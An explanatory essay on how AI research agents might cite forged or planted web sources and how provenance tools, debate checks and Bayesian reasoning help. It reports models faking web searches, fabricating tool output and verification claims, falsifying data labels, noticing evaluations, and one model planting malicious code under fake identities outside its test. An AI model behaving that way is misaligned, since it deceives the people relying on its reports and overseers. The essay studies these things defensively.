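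In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) had people compare answers and judge their accuracy by how well the quoted references supported each claim, which is easier than establishing whether the claim is true. They warned that this gives a model an incentive to choose references that people find convincing, even if these misrepresent the evidence as a whole. References could also be unreliable. For example, when asked whether dreaming of something and making a wish would bring success, WebGPT answered that a wish can come true "by the power of thought".

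The researchers also considered what the model might do if it could fill in forms on websites. They wrote that it "could edit Wikipedia to construct a reliable-looking reference", and that training would probably reinforce such edits if the model stumbled on them, even if no person had demonstrated them.

To see why, let a be the answer and s the passages it quotes. The reward depends only on these:

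reward = R(a, s)

Suppose the model finds the passage s on Wikipedia in one training run, and in another it adds s to Wikipedia before quoting it. The final answer and quotations are the same, so the reward is too. If no genuine page contains a passage as convincing as s, the run with the edit gets a higher reward than an honest run could. Reinforcement learning makes rewarded actions more common, so the model would edit more often, even if it didn't start with a plan to deceive.

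Nakano and colleagues judged the risk from WebGPT itself to be very low, because it could only send queries to Bing and follow existing links, and it was not nearly capable enough to get around those limits. They recommended stronger proof of safety before more capable models got web access, even during training.

Many current agents don't have WebGPT's restrictions. OpenAI's (2026) system card for GPT-6 Astra, the safety report that accompanied the model, describes testing it in email, messaging, web browsing and project management applications. Ron Stoner showed that planting a false claim in a source can work when he edited Wikipedia by hand to add a card-game championship he had invented, and chatbots repeated the claim.

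### What models have fabricated

OpenAI accidentally trained a model to imitate research. According to a passage from the company quoted by the forum user Jayjader, a training bug "inadvertently rewarded superficial web-tool use", so GPT-5.1 used its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. This made up most of the model's deceptive behaviour after release, and OpenAI later tested for it under the name "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations". No source was false in this case, but training reinforced the appearance of research, which supports the general worry behind the WebGPT warning.

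Other models have made up the output of tools. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a digest of Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, describes prompts that required a tool the model didn't have, such as one for querying a database. Earlier models often wrote out a fake query and a fake result. Claude Opus 4.6 avoided hallucinating on 26.0% of these prompts, compared with 84.8% for Mythos Preview.

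The clearest evidence of falsified data comes from Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception. It gave models a simulated research task about AI welfare. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol falsified data labels in 36 of 100 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 17 of 10,000. Astra falsified none in 20,000 further runs in which the prompt explained the harm that inaccurate data would do. Apollo doesn't regard the low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence about how Astra would otherwise behave, because in about half of its samples at the highest reasoning setting, the model's reasoning mentioned that it was being evaluated.

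GPT-5.6 Sol also fabricated results in real work. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes how the model changed an internal research draft to say that an equation had been computed and verified. According to the company's monitoring system, the model knew this was untrue. The accompanying script assigned the expected value instead of calculating it. OpenAI says such behaviour is rare. This case comes closest to planting a source, because a colleague who opened the draft later would have found a record of a verification that never took place and a script that seemed to support it.

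In another test, the UK's AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult cybersecurity challenges in a simulated environment that appeared to have internet access. In some runs, Astra attacked open-source software projects outside the challenge. It created fake identities to deceive developers and made legitimate contributions to gain their trust before submitting malicious code. Astra attacked targets outside the challenge in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. It often considered that the environment might be simulated, so it might act differently on the real web. Astra was also trying to solve the challenge, not to support an answer.

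None of these models published a false source in order to cite it. But none of the tests gave a model a public page it could edit and a reward for citing that page, so they are weak evidence about whether a model would do this. Current models can carry out the separate steps. They have fabricated results, altered documents and, in simulation, submitted false material under invented names.

### Checking quotations against a fixed text

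A program can help guard against invented quotations by comparing each one with the source. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used this check in experiments on debate, a method of supervising AI in which two models argue for opposing answers and a judge decides between them. The questions were about science-fiction stories that the debaters could read and the judge could not.

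Each question had one right and one wrong answer. The debaters argued for three rounds and put their quotations between special tags. A program marked each quotation as verified if it exactly matched part of the story and as unverified if it didn't. Judges had instructions to trust only verified quotations. For comparison, the researchers tested "consultancy", in which a single model argued for an answer that was wrong half the time and the judge could ask it questions.

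| Help available to the judge | Human judges correct | AI judges correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 48% |
| One consultant | 78% | 54% |
| Two debaters | 88% | 76% |

Quotations contributed to these results. When the researchers removed them and left only arguments, the AI judge became less accurate in both debate and consultancy, because a model defending the wrong answer could lie more easily. With only the quotations, the judge did better than with both quotations and arguments. The quotations came from the story, but the surrounding argument could still make them misleading. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) similarly argues that the framing of truthful evidence can affect how a judge interprets it.

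The check proves very little on its own. Let T be the story and q a quotation:

verified(q) = 1 if q appears in T, and 0 otherwise

A score of 1 rules out an invented quotation, but it doesn't show that the quotation means what the debater says or that the next paragraph doesn't contradict it. The opposing debater can point out such problems, but has to find the right passage. When human judges chose the wrong answer, the most common reason was that the debater defending the right answer had argued weakly, usually with poorly chosen quotations.

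The judges in these experiments could rely on the story's text because both debaters had the same text and neither could change it. The questions were about what happened in the story, so the text was also the final authority on the answer. On the web, a model may be able to write the source it cites, and the source may not settle the answer. If a model can write the source, it can get any quotation verified by putting it on a page. The program would correctly report that the quotation matches, but the check would no longer limit what the model could say.

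A model can also weaken the guarantee by choosing which text to quote, even if it writes none of that text itself. Suppose that one page in a hundred contains a sentence supporting a false answer, and that the pages are independent. An agent that reads 300 pages has about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of finding at least one such sentence, and its quotation will be exact. An opponent with its own access to the web could cite the other pages, but that wouldn't help much in a data void.

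Khan and colleagues recognised that their results depended on verifiable evidence. Without it, they wrote, a debater could invent an alternative story and the judge could not find out. They expected debaters in useful versions of debate to quote "trusted sources or data", which leaves open how to tell whether a source deserves trust.

Later studies of debate have had mixed results. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), debate made people 6.9% more accurate about COVID-19 claims, while a single AI adviser made them 1.3% less accurate. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that in one setting, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.85% to 90.40% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.26% to 78.95%, a drop that could be due to chance (p = 0.068). *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026)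 reaches a more optimistic conclusion, but cites earlier work in which every method of supervision succeeded less often as the supervised model became stronger.

Someone reading a research agent's report usually has only one model's account. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) compares this to consultancy, in which many human judges went wrong because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. The comparison is somewhat harsh, since the experimenters made their consultants defend the wrong answer half the time, and an ordinary research agent isn't instructed to do that. But the reader still has no opponent to point out what the agent left out.

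### Can a model fairly check its own work?

The model that wrote a report may not be a reliable checker of its evidence, because models tend to favour their own output. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) had models rank answers to medical questions, then compared the rank each model gave its own answer with the rank other models gave that same answer. This comparison controls for quality, since a model that writes better answers should rank them higher. The models still ranked their own answers higher than other models did. Qwen rarely ranked its own answers first, and the other models almost never did, but Qwen still placed them higher than the others did.

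Hiding the models' names didn't remove the judges' bias toward their own answers. The bias was about 8% smaller when the judges could see the names, the opposite of what the researchers expected. This suggests that a model prefers the kind of answer it would write, whether or not it knows the answer is its own.

A second model may share this preference. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites studies in which AI judges favoured models from their own family or models that behaved similarly. Two models from the same developer are therefore not fully independent checkers. The effect may depend on the task, however. Khan and colleagues found no clear sign that judges gave higher rankings to debaters built on the same model as the judge.

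A model that prefers its own medical answers won't necessarily overlook its own fabrications, and the evidence on whether models do so is mixed. When someone challenged GPT-5.6 Sol about the research draft, it examined the script and found that the claimed calculation had never produced the result. After falsifying labels in Apollo's test, Astra sometimes repeated the false claims to a person or withheld a correction. Asking a model to check its work is therefore worthwhile, but a denial that it made something up is much weaker evidence than an admission.

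Self-checking is more reliable when the result doesn't depend on the model's judgment. A link checker helps, for example, because it tests directly whether an address works. But a model that can publish pages could pass that test by creating the missing page.

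## Signatures, timestamps and web archives

A reliable record of when a page first appeared would make it hard for a model to publish one and then cite it as an older source. Cryptography can supply such records. It can show that a file hasn't changed, whose key signed it, and that it existed by a particular date, but not that its contents are true.

### Hashes

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, called its hash. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 256 bits, which people usually write as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, and even a tiny change gives a very different one. The SHA-256 hash of the word "hello" starts with 2cf24dba, while the hash of "Hello" starts with 185f8db3. Some files must share a hash, because there are more possible files than hashes, but nobody knows a practical way to find two files with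 the same SHA-256 hash.

If a library scans an exhibition catalogue and records the hash of the scan, anyone can later hash the file again and compare the two. A match shows that the file is the same, but not that the catalogue was genuine when the library scanned it. The match also proves nothing if a forger could replace the recorded hash along with the file. Hashes can't directly protect paper, since two scans of the same page differ slightly and so have different hashes.

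### Digital signatures

Anyone can compute a hash, so it doesn't identify who made a file. A digital signature adds this information by using a pair of linked keys. The signer keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key. To sign a file m:

1. The signer computes the hash H(m).
2. The signer combines the hash with the private key to produce a signature, s.
3. The checker hashes the file again and uses the public key to test whether s matches.

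s = Sign(private key, H(m))

Verify(public key, H(m), s) = valid or invalid

Changing one character of the message m changes its hash H(m), so the old signature no longer matches, and nobody can practically make a new one without the private key. The checker still has to know who owns the public key, so a certificate authority signs a certificate that links the key to a name, a device or a web address.

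A valid signature shows that someone with the private key signed the file and that nobody has changed it since. That person may have stolen the key, and the certificate may not reveal much about its holder. Ron Stoner could have obtained a free certificate for 6nimmt.com, the site with the invented card-game championship, but it would have shown only that he controlled the address. If Thomas Germain had signed his page about hula-hooping police officers, the signature would have correctly confirmed that he wrote it, but the page's claims would still have been false.

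### Trusted timestamps

A signer can put any date on a document, so a signature alone doesn't prove when someone made it. A trusted timestamp brings in an outside organisation, the timestamp authority. It receives the file's hash, adds the current time t, and signs the two together:

token = Sign(authority's private key, [H(m), t])

The token shows that the file existed by time t, though the file could be much older. If the authority is honest and keeps its key safe, nobody can get a token today with last year's date on it.

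Timestamps prevent backdating, but a forger could still timestamp a false document now and produce it in ten years, when the timestamp really would be ten years old. Someone could also timestamp ten conflicting predictions and later show people only the one that came true. Timestamps can't help much with old paper documents either. John Drewe couldn't have obtained a 1950s timestamp for the catalogue he forged in about 1993, but genuine catalogues from the 1950s don't have one either, so its absence wouldn't have exposed the forgery.

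### Public append-only logs

An append-only log is a public list whose operator can add entries but can't change or remove them without detection. Certificate authorities, for example, record website certificates in public logs so a site's owner can find out if someone else has obtained a certificate for its address.

These logs usually arrange their hashes in a structure called a Merkle tree. With eight entries, d₁ to d₈, the operator first hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs until one hash, the root, is left:

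h₁ = H(d₁), and so on up to h₈

h₁₂ = H(h₁, h₂), and likewise h₃₄, h₅₆ and h₇₈

h₁₂₃₄ = H(h₁₂, h₃₄) and h₅₆₇₈ = H(h₅₆, h₇₈)

root = H(h₁₂₃₄, h₅₆₇₈)

The operator signs the root and publishes it. To prove that d₃ is in the log, the operator supplies just three hashes: h₄, h₁₂ and h₅₆₇₈. The checker then:

1. hashes d₃ to get h₃;
2. combines h₃ with h₄ to get h₃₄;
3. combines h₁₂ with h₃₄ to get h₁₂₃₄;
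4. combines h₁₂₃₄ with h₅₆₇₈ and compares the result with the published root.

Doubling the number of entries in the log adds only one hash to the proof. A proof for a log of n entries needs about log₂ n hashes, so 2²⁰ (1,048,576) entries require 20. With SHA-256, these take up 640 bytes.

Changing an old entry would change the root. The operator can also use a short list of hashes to prove that today's log contains all of yesterday's, in the same order. An entry inserted late therefore can't pass for an old one, whereas a forged letter can in a paper file with no list of its pages. But a dishonest operator could show different roots to different people, so those monitoring the log have to compare the roots they receive. Someone also has to read the entries, because the log keeps false ones as permanently as true ones. Site owners, for example, have to check it for certificates they didn't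 authorise.

All these tools depend on the underlying mathematics remaining unbroken. Someone who could forge signatures could also backdate them. Archives can protect existing records by adding a new timestamp, made with a stronger algorithm, before the old one becomes unsafe. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said in a joint statement that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithms but said the newer US standards designed to withstand quantum computers were unaffected.

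### Who can add a false entry

Several systems already record where published material came from. Some use cryptography and others rely on an organisation to keep honest records.

| System | Who can add a false entry | Who might notice |
|---|---|---|
| Content Credentials | Someone who stages a scene, or exploits a flaw in a camera or program that signs | People who know the scene, or security researchers |
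| Scholarly identifiers | A publisher, or an author whose work it accepts | Editors and readers who know the subject |
| Wikipedia edit histories | Almost anyone can add false text, but only the site's operators could rewrite the history | Other editors, or people with older copies |
| Web archives | The owner of the saved site, or the archive's operator | Someone with a copy from elsewhere |

### Content Credentials

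Content Credentials are signed records attached to a photograph or other file, following a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). A compatible camera hashes the picture, adds details about how it was taken, and signs the record. According to Nikon's manual, these details include the camera, the date and time, and the photographer. Owners import the camera's certificate from Nikon's online service. Editing software can then add its own signed records, so a viewer can follow the picture's history.

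In May 2026, Canon (2026) announced a system for news organisations, initially in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, that also applies trusted timestamps. These are useful because a photographer can set a camera's clock to the wrong date.

Content Credentials record how someone made a picture, but they don't show whether the scene was staged. The Beltracchis photographed Helene posing as her grandmother with forged paintings behind her, and a camera with Content Credentials would have given that picture a valid signature. The recorded date would have exposed it, since the print was supposed to be decades old. But the Beltracchis could have used a camera without credentials, and their absence isn't suspicious because most genuine photographs don't have them.

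### The Nikon flaw

Nikon launched its own authenticity service in August 2025 with an update for one camera, the Z6III. The service was aimed mainly at media organisations and creators. About a week later, a user called Horshack found a way to bypass it, as described in Nikon Rumors' *Major vulnerability in Nikon’s C2PA feature on the Z6 III* (2025).

The Nikon Z6 III can blend several exposures into one picture, and the photographer can choose an existing raw file, the largely unprocessed data from a camera's sensor, as the first exposure. PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* (2025) explains that the camera signed the blended picture even if the raw file had no credentials, and that the picture then passed authentication checks. Horshack also discussed an encoder for creating raw files, which suggests that the first exposure didn't have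 to be a photograph.

The error was in the camera's software, which signed a picture without checking where all of it had come from. Nobody had stolen a key or broken the cryptography. The hash matched, the signature was valid, and the certificate was genuine, so a viewer who checked the signature correctly would have reached the wrong conclusion about the picture's origin.

Nikon confirmed the problem on 4 September, according to its email to users in Nikon Rumors' *Nikon sent out a new notice*, and suspended the service. It then announced it would invalidate every certificate issued since the launch. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) quotes Nikon's statement that the credentials on pictures from that period were "no longer valid and cannot be used as proof of provenance". Honest photographs lost their credentials too, because a valid signature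 no longer distinguished them from false ones.

A trusted timestamp can sometimes keep older signatures usable. If a thief steals a key in June, a picture timestamped in May is still credible. A timestamp wouldn't have helped here, because the Z6III's feature had the flaw from the start.

Revoking certificates also works only if the people checking a picture learn of the revocation. Heise online's *Photo news* reports that other checking sites continued to accept the falsified images after Nikon switched off its own verification service. The same picture could therefore fail on one site and pass on another. The damage was probably small, because Nikon had labelled the feature a beta version and Horshack found the flaw quickly. But Horshack found it by testing the camera, and examining the signatures on individual pictures would not have revealed it.

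### Scholarly identifiers

When a publisher registers a DOI for a paper, it gives the registration agency the paper's title, authors, date and web address. The record shows which organisation registered the paper, but the agency doesn't review the research. A DOI lookup would have correctly identified the Cureus article on bixonimania, even though the article described the invented eye disease as an emerging condition.

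A publisher can correct or replace the text behind a DOI while the identifier stays the same, so a DOI does not fix the text as a hash does. This is useful for adding a retraction notice, but a reader who follows the link may not see the version that an AI system read. For example, the preprint server that hosted the second bixonimania paper later replaced it with a withdrawal notice. A dated copy or a hash of the original file would help establish what was there before.

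Identifiers for people have a similar limit. Researchers can register themselves with ORCID, which gives each a number to distinguish them from others with the same name. The number can link papers by the same account holder, but it doesn't prove that the person has the expertise they claim or even exists.

### Wikipedia edit histories

Wikipedia keeps the earlier versions of each article, with the time of every edit and the account that made it. A reader can compare any two versions and find out when a sentence first appeared. Most websites offer less. This history would have helped anyone who doubted Stoner's championship. It showed when the claim entered the article, and the paragraph cited a website that Stoner had only recently bought, but nobody seems to have looked closely for over a year.

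The history records edits, so it can be accurate and still contain any number of false statements. Because it is not a cryptographic log, readers rely on the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs the site, to keep the database honestly. Administrators can also hide old versions from public view. However, Wikimedia publishes copies of the database for anyone to download, so someone with an older copy could detect a secret change to the history, much as the National Art Library's second catalogue exposed Drewe's replacement.

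### What a saved web page shows

The Internet Archive's Wayback Machine, the most popular web archive, held more than 900 billion saved pages in January 2025. *The Power to Never Be Wrong* (Kirchner, Tsoukaladelis et al., 2025) reports that patent lawyers use such archives to establish when someone first described an invention in public.

A saved page is good evidence that the archive received certain material at a certain time, but people often treat it as proof of what every visitor saw. Kirchner and colleagues tested this assumption on eight archives, using websites they had built. They asked each archive to save at least 195 pages, studied how it collected and displayed them, and found that every archive was vulnerable in some way.

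A site's owner could usually recognise an archive's visit and send it a different page from the one ordinary visitors saw. The owner of a planted page could use this to have an archive save a harmless version. If an AI system then cited the false version, the archived copy would appear to show that the system had made a mistake.

At seven of the eight archives, the owner could also change how a saved page looked long after the archive had captured it. To keep pages working, these archives try to save the small programs that make maps scroll or menus open, and those programs can sometimes load newer material. A hash of the stored file might not reveal the change, because the file could stay the same while readers saw something different.

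These weaknesses are limited, because the researchers could alter only saved copies of their own sites. An outsider couldn't have used the same methods to rewrite a newspaper's archived article. Kirchner and colleagues reported the problems to all eight archives in April 2025. Seven replied, and Perma.cc, a paid service from Harvard's Library Innovation Lab, had fixed some of the problems by the time the study came out.

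### Altered pages at archive.today

Archive.today was the archive that resisted later changes by site owners. It saves the final appearance of a page and removes the scripts, so nothing is left to load new material. This does not protect against changes by the archive's own operator, whose identity is unknown.

In January 2026 archive.today began using its visitors' browsers to flood a small blog, Gyrovague, with requests. The blog's author, Jani Patokallio, had written about the archive's operator in 2023. A user of the forum Hacker News reported the attack on 14 January. A Wikipedia editor raised it on 5 February, and two days later editors opened a discussion about what to do with archive.today. English Wikipedia had nearly 700,000 links to the site. *English Wikipedia deprecates archive.today after DDoS against blog, altered content* (Mitchsavl, 2026), an account in Wikipedia's newsletter,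 describes how the discussion ended.

On 18 February evidence emerged that the operator had altered some saved pages, replacing one of the operator's aliases with Patokallio's name. Patokallio writes in Gyrovague's *archive.yesterday* that the articles had nothing to do with him and that archive.today soon reversed the changes. He is a party to the dispute, but Mitchsavl's account matches his on the main point. On 20 February the editors decided to stop using the archive and remove existing links to it.

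Before the tampering came to light, editors who disagreed mainly objected that Wikipedia would lose the only surviving copies of many sources. After it did, a commenter complained that the discussion had closed just over seven hours after a report of altered pages, and asked how one unusual case could show that the archive tampered with pages in general. Another editor replied that the discussion contained links to archived copies of the altered pages. Such copies matter because archive.today's own pages no longer showed the changes.

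The objection has some force, because nearly all the saved pages may be accurate. Neither Mitchsavl nor Patokallio gives a count of the altered ones. But the operator had shown they were able and willing to change a page over a personal quarrel, and readers had no general way to find other changes. Hilary Jenkinson's argument for trusting an archive assumes that the keeper has no reason to tamper with the records, but this keeper had one.

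If archive.today had recorded a hash of each page in an independent public log when it saved the page, anyone could have detected the later edits by hashing the saved page again. This would not have revealed changes that the operator made before recording the hash. To detect those, a checker would need a copy that somebody else made at about the same time.

The English Wikipedia decision initially applied only to that edition. An administrator declined a request to block the archive across all Wikimedia projects, because too many sites had too many links to it for one community to decide. According to Patokallio, archive.today began redirecting Wikipedia's readers to the Tehran Times in June, and an anonymous user threatened to delete the saved pages Wikipedia linked to. The global ban followed on 15 June.

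Other archives may not be able to fill the gap. Techdirt's *340 Local News Outlets Now Blocking The Internet Archive* (2026) reports that more than 340 local American news outlets were limiting the Internet Archive's access by June 2026, and several major publishers had done the same because they feared that AI companies would collect their articles from it. These limits also make it harder to recognise fake local news sites, such as those that ChatGPT cited before the midterm elections. A site with no old copies in the archive may be only a few weeks old, or it may belong to a long-established newspaper that blocks the archive.

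## Checks that a forger cannot control

A signature or an archived copy can help date a page, but neither can show whether one forger made all the pages that agree. A short calculation gives a rough idea of how much evidence their agreement provides and how much a check outside the forger's control would add.

### The value of documents that agree

Suppose a seller makes a claim about a painting's history, and a buyer looks for n documents that ought to exist if the claim is true. Let:

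- p be the chance that each document would survive if the claim were true;
- r be the chance that innocent error would produce such a document if the claim were false;
- f be the chance that a false claim comes with a forger, who supplies every document.

The likelihood ratio compares the chance of finding all n documents if the claim is true with the chance if it is false:

ratio = pⁿ / (f + (1 − f) × rⁿ)

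If the claim is true, the buyer sees all n documents only if they all survived, which has probability pⁿ. If it is false, either a forger supplied them all or n innocent errors happened to agree. The buyer's new odds are the initial odds multiplied by the ratio of the probability of seeing these documents if the claim is true to the probability if it is false.

The table uses p = 0.8, r = 0.1 and initial odds of 1 to 10 that the claim is true, or about a 9% chance. The last column adds an outside check, such as asking the artist's family. A true claim would pass this check 70% of the time and a false one 2% of the time, so passing multiplies the odds by 35. All these numbers are illustrative.

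| Documents | Ratio if f = 0 | Ratio if f = 5% | Chance the claim is true if f = 5% | Same, after passing the outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None considered | 1 | 1 | 9% | 78% |
| 1 | 8 | 5.5 | 36% | 95% |
| 3 | 512 | 10.0 | 50% | 97% |
| 6 | 262,144 | 5.2 | 34% | 95% |
| 14 | About 4.4 trillion | 0.9 | 8% | 75% |

If forgery were impossible, three documents would make the claim 98% likely. With a 5% chance of a forger, three documents raise the probability only to 50%, and with six it is only 34%. Extra documents lower the probability because real files usually have gaps. A true claim would have all six documents only 26% of the time, while a forged file would always have all six. With these numbers, the probability peaks at 52%, when there are two documents. A buyer who ignored the documents and relied on one passed outside check would reach 78%.

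Even if genuine documents were never lost, the ratio could not exceed 1/f, which is 20 here. This ceiling is much higher when forgery is rare. If only one false claim in a thousand had a forger behind it, three documents would give a ratio of 256 and six would give 262. Documents are therefore still good evidence for claims that nobody would gain much by faking.

The formula assumes that documents survive independently, but a family may keep all its papers in one box. If six documents survive or disappear together, with an 80% chance of survival, the ratio is 16 instead of 5. The buyer also has to decide in advance which documents to look for, because the formula doesn't fit a seller who shows six papers without saying how many others are missing. The formula also assumes that only false claims attract forgers, but medieval owners forged charters to replace genuine ones that had burned.

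The assumption about the outside check matters most, because the 2% figure has to hold even when there is a forger. Once three documents have turned up, a forger is responsible in 98% of the cases where the claim is false. If that forger could also arrange a pass nine times out of ten, passing the check would slightly lower the odds that the claim is true instead of multiplying them by 35. John Drewe arranged such a pass when he sent a painting's owner to an authentication firm he had invented.

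### When agreement is too good to be true

Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, found a similar effect in police identity parades. Drawing on earlier experiments, they assumed that a witness picks a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one 13% of the time. They also assumed that 1% of parades are biased, perhaps because the suspect stands out, and that witnesses at these parades pick the suspect 90% of the time, guilty or not.

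Starting from even odds, the probability of guilt rises until three witnesses agree and then falls, never reaching 95%. Even if only one identity parade in 10,000 is biased, ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence than three.

Gunn and colleagues also apply their model to the Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish court, which acquitted a defendant if all 23 judges voted to convict. They argue that this rule had a sound statistical basis. The Talmud passage they quote gives a procedural reason instead: the court had to wait a day in the hope of finding new points for the defence. They acknowledge that the judges talked to each other, so their votes weren't independent.

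In these examples, the bias is equally likely whether the suspect is guilty or innocent. As more witnesses agree, their evidence therefore becomes worthless, and the probability of guilt returns to 50%. If a forger appears only when the claim is false, the evidence can make the claim less likely than it was at the start, as fourteen documents do in the table.

Another of their examples concerns software that tests whether a number is prime. Each repetition of the test cuts the chance of wrongly accepting a number by at least a factor of four. But a memory fault can make the program accept every number, and repetition can't reduce the error rate below the chance of that fault. Error-correcting memory helps much more than further repetition. For the same reason, a buyer who has several documents from one seller will usually learn more by investigating the seller than by asking for another document.

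Missing evidence can matter too. *The paradoxical nature of easily improvable evidence* (2022) describes cases in which one more weak but favourable result makes a hypothesis less likely. In its model, the numbers of weak and strong results both depend on how much interest the hypothesis attracts, so another weak result can suggest that people looked hard and still found nothing better. For the same reason, a dozen supportive letters might be suspicious if the dealer's stock book has no matching entry.

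*Reconciling Bayesian Epistemology and Narration-based Approaches to Judiciary Fact-finding* (2017) includes a similar test for stories told in court. The test is whether the story, together with the evidence already presented, implies that some further evidence should be available. That evidence can be any item from a group of possible ones. Glafira Rosales got around this test by explaining why Mr X had left no receipts, letters or dealers' records. In the formula, her story lowered p for every document, so the missing ones counted less against her.

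### Six steps for checking an AI-cited claim

The checks that exposed the forgeries suggest a procedure for a claim that an AI system supports with several web pages:

1. Trace the citations to their roots. Follow each page's own sources until they reach someone who claims first-hand knowledge, or run out. This is like asking an archive for the original of a photocopy.
2. Count the separate origins. Five pages that all rely on one report count as one document.
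3. Date the first appearance. Find the earliest saved copy of the page and the earliest mention of the claim, and compare versions of the page to see whether its story has changed.
4. Look for shared templates or ownership. Repeated wording, a common advertising account or web addresses registered within minutes of each other can link sites that seem unrelated, as the shared typewriters linked the letters at Kew.
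5. Find a copy by another route. Search a library or registry that the page's author doesn't control, and open the cited page again from a different internet connection.
6. Ask the named author or institution, using contact details from somewhere other than the page.

Tracing sources and looking for shared ownership help show how many documents there really are, which keeps n from being set too high. A suspicious date is a reason to raise f. The last two steps are outside checks, and only they are likely to raise confidence much.

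Luo and colleagues recommend several of these measures, including checking links between publishers, page histories and times of first appearance, and reopening cited pages from an independent location. These are proposals for future research, so it isn't known how well the full procedure would work.

Reopening the page is worthwhile because a website can show an AI agent or a web archive different content from what it shows people. None of the 34 studies that Luo and colleagues reviewed had examined this trick, or an attack by a company that supplies the agent's search results or downloads pages for it. Opening the page without that company's service would help detect both problems.

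A forger could defeat most of the first four steps by giving each page a different invented source, hiding who owns the sites, and publishing long before anyone looks, but this takes more work and creates more chances to make a mistake. The last two steps are harder to defeat because the forger has to interfere with someone else's records or staff. Drewe interfered with a library's records but missed the second copy of the catalogue.

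### A worked example

Suppose a research agent reports that a 2009 hospital trial found that dorvane, a herbal extract, halved the number of migraines. The agent cites a health magazine, a clinic's blog, an online encyclopedia, a supplement review site, and a PDF of the trial report. All five pages exist and contain the claim. The extract, the trial and the pages are invented for this example.

| Step | Finding | Possible innocent explanation |
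|---|---|---|
| Trace the citations | The magazine and the clinic cite the encyclopedia, which cites the PDF. The review site cites nothing. | Writers often rely on encyclopedias |
| Count the origins | The review site repeats an arithmetic mistake in the PDF, so all five pages probably have one origin | The reviewer copied the figures without checking them |
| Date the first appearance | The PDF is dated 2009, but there is no saved copy or mention of the trial before March 2026 | The hospital recently scanned an old report |
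| Look for shared ownership | The clinic and the review site share an advertising account with a shop that sells dorvane | Sellers also publicise genuine trials |
| Find another route | A university library has the hospital's research report for 2009, which doesn't list the trial | The report lists only larger trials |
| Ask the institution | The hospital's research office has no record of the trial or its lead author | Some records are missing |

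None of these findings would prove forgery alone, but together they considerably lower the odds that the claim is true. A reader who treated the five pages as independent and ignored the possibility of forgery would get a likelihood ratio of 8⁵, or 32,768. With initial odds of 1 to 10, that makes the claim almost certain. Treating the pages as one document, with a 5% chance of a forger, reduces the probability to 36%. The recent date and the link to the shop justify assuming a higher chance of a forger. If that chance is 30%, the probability falls to 18%.

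The research report and the research office probably rely on the same hospital records, so it is safer to count them as one outside check. In the earlier example, a true claim fails the check 30% of the time and a false one 98% of the time, so a failed check multiplies the odds that the claim is true by about 0.31. The probability that it is true drops to 6%, lower than before the reader saw any of the pages. If the hospital had confirmed the trial, the probability would have been 88%.

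The agent could say that all five pages appear to depend on one document and that the hospital has no record of the trial, but it shouldn't report that the trial never happened. Someone who only wanted an idea of what people say about dorvane might stop after the second step, but someone deciding whether to take it should want the hospital's answer.

### Where the comparison with art fails

A paper document preserves evidence of how someone forged it. When the V&A prepared Drewe's catalogues for loan, its conservators would normally have replaced or isolated the rusty staples and removed the dust. They left both in place because Drewe had rusted the staples and the dust was police fingerprint powder. The owner of a web page, however, can delete or change it without leaving a visible mark, and a later reader may have nothing to examine unless someone saved a copy.

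Some websites keep better records of changes than an archive does. The Tate's archivist had to guess how and when a photograph had got into the Hanover Gallery album. A reader of Wikipedia's edit history can often find the date of a change in minutes, but may learn little from the account name about who made it.

The largest difference between Drewe's forgeries and false web pages is cost. Drewe paid Myatt for each painting, forged documents by hand and had to visit reading rooms where staff might catch him. Someone publishing false web pages can make fifty for little more than the cost of one and try again if nobody finds them. In March 2026, investigators for a consumer television show invented a fitness tracker called Apollo-9 and filled the web with fake expert reviews, rankings and customer testimonials. According to Bi and colleagues, several chatbots then listed it among their top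 recommendations.

When forgery is easier, f is higher because people will forge evidence for claims that once wouldn't have been worth the trouble. The formula also becomes more realistic, since a forger might manage to plant only one or two of six documents in an archive but can easily supply all six on the web.

A buyer can spend months investigating one painting, but a research agent may cite dozens of pages within minutes, and nobody will write to an institution about every one. Outside checks are best saved for the few claims on which the report's conclusion depends, while software does more of the routine comparison.

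Asking the named author also works better for art documents, because they usually impersonate someone. A gallery can say that it never issued a catalogue. Thomas Germain was the named author of his own story about hula-hooping police officers and could have repeated it if asked, so it would be more useful to ask the Portland police.

### Limiting the influence of each source

Software can also limit how much any one page affects an answer. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, introduced a method called RobustRAG ("RAG" stands for retrieval-augmented generation). One version works as follows:

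1. The system retrieves ten passages, and a language model answers the question from each passage separately.
2. A program extracts the keywords from each answer and counts each keyword once per answer.
3. The program discards keywords that appear in too few answers.
4. The model writes a final answer from the remaining keywords, without seeing the passages again.

If one passage says that Mount Fuji is the world's highest mountain and the rest say Everest, "Fuji" appears in only one answer and the program discards it. The false passage can't affect the answers drawn from the others, because the model processes each passage separately.

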